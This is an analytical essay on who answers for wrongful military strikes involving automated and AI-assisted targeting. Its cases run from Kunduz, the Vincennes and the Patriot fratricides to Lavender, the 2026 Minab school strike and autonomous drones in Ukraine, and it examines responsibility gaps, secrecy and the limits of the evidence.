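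U.S. Central Command published a redacted report in April 2016. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, through measures such as reprimands and removal from command, but nobody faced a court-martial. The report found breaches of the law of armed conflict but concluded that they were not war crimes because nobody had meant to attack a hospital. Médecins Sans Frontières wanted an independent international inquiry, but this required the consent of the United States and Afghanistan, which was never given.

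In Kabul on 29 August 2021, an American drone crew killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. People, not the drone, selected the target. Analysts had followed Ahmadi's white Toyota on video for about eight hours after a warning about a similar car, and apparently thought the water containers he was loading were explosives. The most senior American general called the attack a "righteous strike". The Pentagon admitted the mistake a week after the *New York Times* published evidence from security cameras and Ahmadi's colleagues.

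The Air Force's inspector general found that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch. He found no breach of the law, but he blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. In December the Pentagon decided not to punish anyone.

That outcome was typical. Later the same month, the *New York Times* journalist Azmat Khan published findings from more than 1,300 confidential Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties, mostly in Iraq and Syria. None of the records contained a finding of wrongdoing or a disciplinary action. Kunduz was therefore an exception among strikes in which people chose the target, and any argument that machines cause a lack of accountability should compare them with this record.

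### The *Vincennes* and the Patriots

Automated air defences killed people by mistake long before the present debate. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the aircraft and displayed its data. The system's recordings show that the airliner was climbing and sending a civilian code. But crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship, and one reported a military code, probably picked up from another aircraft on the ground at the airport the airliner had left. The captain, who was also fighting Iranian gunboats, gave the order to fire.

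Navy investigators could locate the error unusually well by comparing the crew's reports with the system's recorded data. The Defense Secretary nevertheless accepted advice to discipline nobody, and the captain later received a medal for his service in command of the ship. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability.

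On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile system automatically misclassified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery received no signal identifying the aircraft as friendly, probably because of a fault on the Tornado. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired, killing both airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams. Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, an American Navy pilot, after his aircraft also appeared to be an incoming missile.

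The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were much broader than the threat from Iraq required, and that the army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. The crew could have held their fire, but they saw no good reason to on their display and had learned to treat hesitation as dangerous. The US Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, later recommended giving operators more control.

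No member of either Patriot crew is publicly known to have faced a court-martial, nor is anyone who wrote the classification criteria or the training. It may have been right to spare the crews. Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone predicts that the nearest operators would take the blame, but here both they and the people further away largely escaped it.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's army has used two decision-support systems in Gaza. The Gospel recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender marks people as potential targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army had once found about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the Gospel produced 100 in a day. Lavender became widely known in April 2024, when the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published the accounts of six unnamed intelligence officers in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner *Local Call*.

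The officers said Lavender scored people in Gaza by how closely their data resembled those of known militants, and that at one point it had marked up to 37,000 people. After staff checked a sample by hand and judged about 90% of the results correct, the army let officers rely on Lavender's output. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers also said the army was willing in the first weeks of the war to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

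If the 10% error rate held for all 37,000 people Lavender marked, about 3,700 of them were marked wrongly. Nobody outside the army knows how many of those 3,700 the army attacked.

The army replied that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. It denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one, and said that analysts must independently examine each target and confirm that it meets the legal conditions. The two accounts of this examination can both be true, because an army directive may require it even though officers in a hurry spend 20 seconds on it. But the army's denial that any AI predicts who is a terrorist directly contradicts the officers' account.

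The six officers' accounts support one another and contain details that would be odd to invent, but readers cannot question the officers or check how many units worked this way. Logs showing how long reviewers spent on each name and what else they consulted would settle much of the dispute, but the army has not released them. No soldier is publicly known to have been disciplined for approving a target because Lavender had marked it.

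The army acted differently that same month, after its drones killed seven aid workers from the charity World Central Kitchen. Within days it dismissed two officers and reprimanded three others. The charity had coordinated its route with the army, most of the victims were foreigners, and investigators could easily find out who had ordered the attack. A family in Gaza whose building was destroyed in a strike may not know whom the army was trying to kill, let alone whether software had proposed him as a target.

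### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab during morning lessons. The building had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval base. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) reports that the site gained a fence, three public entrances, a sports field and blue and pink walls between 2013 and 2016.

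Nobody has published a final count of the dead. Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* quotes an Iranian ambassador whose figure of 150 covered only students. Iranian state media gave a total of 168, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) repeats a figure of at least 175 that Iranian authorities gave the *New York Times*. The later counts in Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) are lower than both totals, with 156 deaths according to the Minab prosecutor and 157, including 123 children, according to independent investigators.

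A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed at least 178 civilian deaths to two American strikes that day. It placed 22 of them at a sports complex in Lamerd, leaving 156 for Minab, which supports the lower counts. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) quoted an Iranian-American journalist who objected that every figure then available came from the regime.

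The sequence of the strikes is also uncertain, which affects who might be to blame. The school's principal reportedly moved the children into a prayer room after one missile hit, and telephoned their parents to collect them. The next missile hit that room. Just Security reported three missiles, but later reports gave the number as two. A caption in the Fox News report puts two strikes about 40 minutes apart, while a munitions expert who examined images for Stewart and Ali thought the impacts were nearly simultaneous. If 40 minutes passed, someone may have had time to look at the damage and stop the second attack.

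### What people at Minab's targeting desks knew

By 11 March, a preliminary American inquiry had found that officers at Central Command created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Bloomberg's reporters interviewed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation and gave a fuller account in *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which the Los Angeles Times published in September.

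According to these officials, one intelligence analyst had noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Like the annex in the radar case, the analyst's note never reached the people who needed it.

Before the war, the administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left staff less time to check each one. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also dismantled most of the units that the Pentagon built up after the Kabul strike to reduce civilian harm. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and it did not review the school. Such a review was routine but not required, and the officials could not say whether it would have caught the mistake.

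The UN mission gives a different reason for the attack, finding that American forces had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, as reported in The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Both accounts could be true, but investigators would look at different people for each. An old label is the fault of whoever maintained the database or failed to check it. If new intelligence placed a commander in the building, someone had recently had a reason to examine the building closely.

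### Whether AI caused the mistake at Minab

Central Command was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data sources and helps staff prepare target lists. Work on these lists that had once taken hours now took minutes. Staff entered the school into Maven with its old classification, and the school came up as a recommended target for the first day. The officials told Bloomberg that some staff had relied too much on Maven and expected it to warn them about outdated intelligence, though nobody could explain why they expected this.

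Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding errors in it, and that no evidence implicates its software. In March, officials had also thought an AI system was unlikely to be the source of the error. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) notes that no available report shows an AI deciding by itself to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, says people make the final decision.

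These claims are consistent with the officials' complaint. Maven did not create the false label, and people approved the attack. But if staff believed that the software checked the age of the intelligence, they had a reason not to check it themselves. Just Security raises the possibility that the software "laundered" the old classification by making it look like the result of fresh analysis, but nobody has yet shown that any particular officer mistook it for that.

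Outdated records can lead to mistaken strikes even without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after planners relied on an outdated map. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. At Minab, the software probably mattered most because it saved hours in which someone might have looked at a recent photograph. The people who set the timetable decided how to use that time.

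After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target. One person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded such AI checks. This may save lives, but staff who prematurely assumed that Maven would warn them now have more reason to expect warnings, so they will need to know what the new function misses.

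### The investigation that nobody has published

In March, Hegseth promised to share the truth about Minab when the Pentagon had it. Central Command appointed a general from outside the command to investigate. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had put off a related intelligence review. By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that the main report had been nearly complete for several months.

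The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October 2026 that Hegseth's advisers had told some Pentagon staff they intended to hold the report until after the elections, though they had not set a date. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give a congressional committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. Since the Pentagon says the investigation is still under way, it could postpone that deadline by not declaring the report finished.

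The United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility, and no officer had publicly answered for the strike. The UN mission concluded that the attack was a war crime and that the United States had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". Gulf News reported that the State Department rejected the findings and accused the UN Human Rights Council, which had set up the mission, of anti-American rhetoric and antisemitism. *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that the mission also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity in the same report, which hostility to the United States would not explain.

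The mission's finding would still not be enough for a criminal court, because it attributes awareness of the risk to a country, and a prosecutor would have to show that a particular person was aware. The officer who approved the target may never have heard of the analyst's note. Just Security considers a court-martial for dereliction of duty more realistic, for example over the failure to update the data. Human Rights Watch has called on the United States to discipline or prosecute those responsible. Before either could happen, the Pentagon would have to say whose job it was to update the data.

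### Drones that choose their own target

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, and killed three people, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. The main account is *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a *New York Times* report that the *San Juan Daily Star* republished.

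The headline makes a stronger claim than the article. Ukrainian officers and drone experts say that people programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station and that, once close, it searched for a kind of object it had been trained to recognise, most likely a propane tank. If this account is right, software chose the tank, but people had already chosen a civilian petrol station in a city. They could know that the drone might kill a customer without predicting which tank it would pick. The drone also seems to have hit the wall before it reached a tank, so poor steering may have contributed more to the deaths than poor target selection.

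The evidence is better than for most claims of this kind, though much of it comes from one side. Investigators found no antennas on the drones, which is evidence against a remote pilot using radio. They found unencrypted Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers containing images of the terrain and code showing what the drones could recognise. The *New York Times* photographed such computers in two drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. That confirms only the hardware, because the same computer could steer a drone to fixed coordinates. The claim that the computer chose the target depends on the code, which Ukrainian officials have described.

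No one has publicly identified a suspect. A prosecutor would want to know who put the petrol station into the drone's mission and who trained it to look for propane tanks, and those people are presumably in Russia. Nvidia says it sells the computer to students and developers, among others, and does not sell it in Russia, though resellers offer it widely. Nvidia is in much the same position as a shop that sells a kitchen knife without knowing what the customer wants it for.

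Ukraine has also tested weapons of this kind. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, confirmed to the *New York Times* in late July that one Ukrainian test had been entirely autonomous. His statement is good evidence that Ukraine ran the test, but weak evidence of which targets the weapon could distinguish. Outsiders would need both the wreckage and the software records to establish what such a weapon attacked and why. If an army tests one on the enemy, the wreckage falls on the enemy's side and the army keeps the records.

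In 2021, a UN panel of experts wrote that forces in Libya had hunted retreating fighters with drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". Many news outlets announced the first killing by an autonomous robot, though the panel had not stated that a Kargu-2 killed anyone or that one had attacked without an operator.

### Kherson, where the operator is watching

Russian operators fly small drones with live cameras over the Ukrainian city of Kherson from across the river Dnipro, and have used them to drop grenades on people who were cycling, waiting for buses or tending gardens. In May 2025, the UN's commission of inquiry on Ukraine concluded that such attacks had killed almost 150 civilians in and around the city since July 2024 and amounted to crimes against humanity. Russia denies targeting civilians.

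In these attacks, the drone carries the grenade and the camera, and a person does everything else. The operator sees someone on a bicycle, has time to recognise a civilian, and attacks. He has every capacity that moral agency requires and misuses it. The evidence is fairly strong, since Russian channels have posted videos of attacks online and survivors have described drones following them.

These cases lack a court that can get hold of the suspect. The International Criminal Court has jurisdiction over war crimes in Ukraine but no police force, and Russia does not hand over its soldiers. Ukrainian courts can try a suspect in his absence, but he will not go to prison while he stays in Russia. Requiring a human in the loop would change nothing in Kherson, because a human is already in the loop in the strikes there.

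The live video is also evidence of what the operator could see when he released the grenade. The drone in Zaporizhzhia had no pilot watching the petrol station. If armies replace piloted drones with autonomous ones, prosecutors may lose some of their best proof that an attacker knew he was killing a civilian, and will have to rely on mission files and training data instead.

### Why nobody answered

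| Case | What the machine did | What people decided and knew | Who answered | How well established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kunduz, 2015 | Pointed first to a field, later to the right building | The crew chose the hospital from a description | 16 people disciplined, none tried | Well, by the military's own inquiry |
| Kabul, 2021 | Supplied video | Analysts misread an aid worker's day | Nobody | Well, after press reports |
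| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Displayed correct data | The captain fired on false reports from his crew | Nobody disciplined; state compensation | Well on the data, less so on the setting |
| Patriots, 2003 | Classified friendly aircraft as missiles | Crews trusted the classification | Nobody publicly tried | Fairly well |
| Lavender, from 2023 | Marked people as suspected militants | Officers reportedly approved some in 20 seconds | Nobody publicly | Disputed |
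| Minab, 2026 | Helped put the school on a target list | Staff relied on an old label; an analyst had noted changes | Nobody publicly | Well on the school, poorly on AI's part |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Reportedly chose an object near a petrol station | Programmers chose the station | Nobody publicly | Partly; the code is known from one side |
| Kherson, since 2024 | Carried a camera and a grenade | Operators saw civilians and attacked | Few, if any, in custody | Well on the pattern, less so on individual operators |

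"Nobody" in the table can stand for three different failures. In some strikes, nobody was culpable. This is the responsibility gap that Matthias and Sparrow described, and the careful version of the radar case is an example. None of the real cases is a clear example. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado may have been blameless, but somebody had written criteria that were far too broad for Iraq, and at Minab, a photograph would have shown the school.

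In other strikes, someone was probably culpable, but outsiders cannot identify them. The programmers of the Zaporizhzhia drone are unknown, and a family in Gaza cannot find out which officer approved a name as a target. An army can cause this problem by dividing work among many people, keeping no records, or keeping its records secret. Better logs would help identify the culpable person, but they would not help with a true accident, because no one is culpable for one.

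In the remaining failure, investigators know who acted, but nobody pursues that person. The Pentagon knew who had ordered the Kabul strike, and the Navy knew who had commanded the *Vincennes*, but their superiors judged that these people did not deserve punishment. The superiors may have been right about some of them, but a military that judges its own members has an interest in clearing them, so such cases call for an outside investigator. In Kherson, Ukraine has strong reason to pursue the operators but cannot reach them, and holding them accountable would require arresting them.

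Minab could still be either kind of case. The Pentagon's investigators may know whose duty it was to check the school, in which case the Pentagon has so far chosen not to act publicly. Or they may have found that dozens of people each assumed that someone else, or Maven, had checked it. Only the report can show which is true, and the families need to know that to decide whether to demand a trial or a change in the rules.

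### How secrecy distorts the record

Almost every source on these strikes has something to gain. Iran benefits from a high death toll and the Pentagon from delay. Palantir has a product to protect. Ukraine wants other governments to fear Russian drones and restrict the supply of chips. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg asked for anonymity, which protects them from punishment but also lets them choose which failures to describe. Some of them may prefer to blame software or Hegseth's cuts rather than their colleagues. A claim deserves more trust when it goes against the speaker's interests, as the American inquiry did when it found early on that American missiles had probably hit the school.

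The public version of the *Vincennes* inquiry report omitted the fact that the ship was in Iranian waters when it fired. Admiral William Crowe, who was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the time of the strike, acknowledged this on television four years later. The omission made the captain's decisions look more defensive than they were, though it did not alter what the Aegis system had recorded.

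The cases that become public are also unusual. The Kabul strike came to light because reporters could visit Ahmadi's home and obtain video from his workplace. In a village that no journalist can reach, a similar strike may remain in the records as a success, as the strike in the radar case did for two days. The public would probably also never hear about a strike that a machine helped to prevent, for example if Maven led an officer to cancel an attack on a clinic.

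These cases cannot show how often machines cause wrongful deaths, or whether they cause more than people would. Measuring this would require the number of strikes made with and without these systems, an independent check on a random sample of each, and a record of what each reviewer saw before approving a strike. Armies that use these systems could collect all of this, but none has published it.
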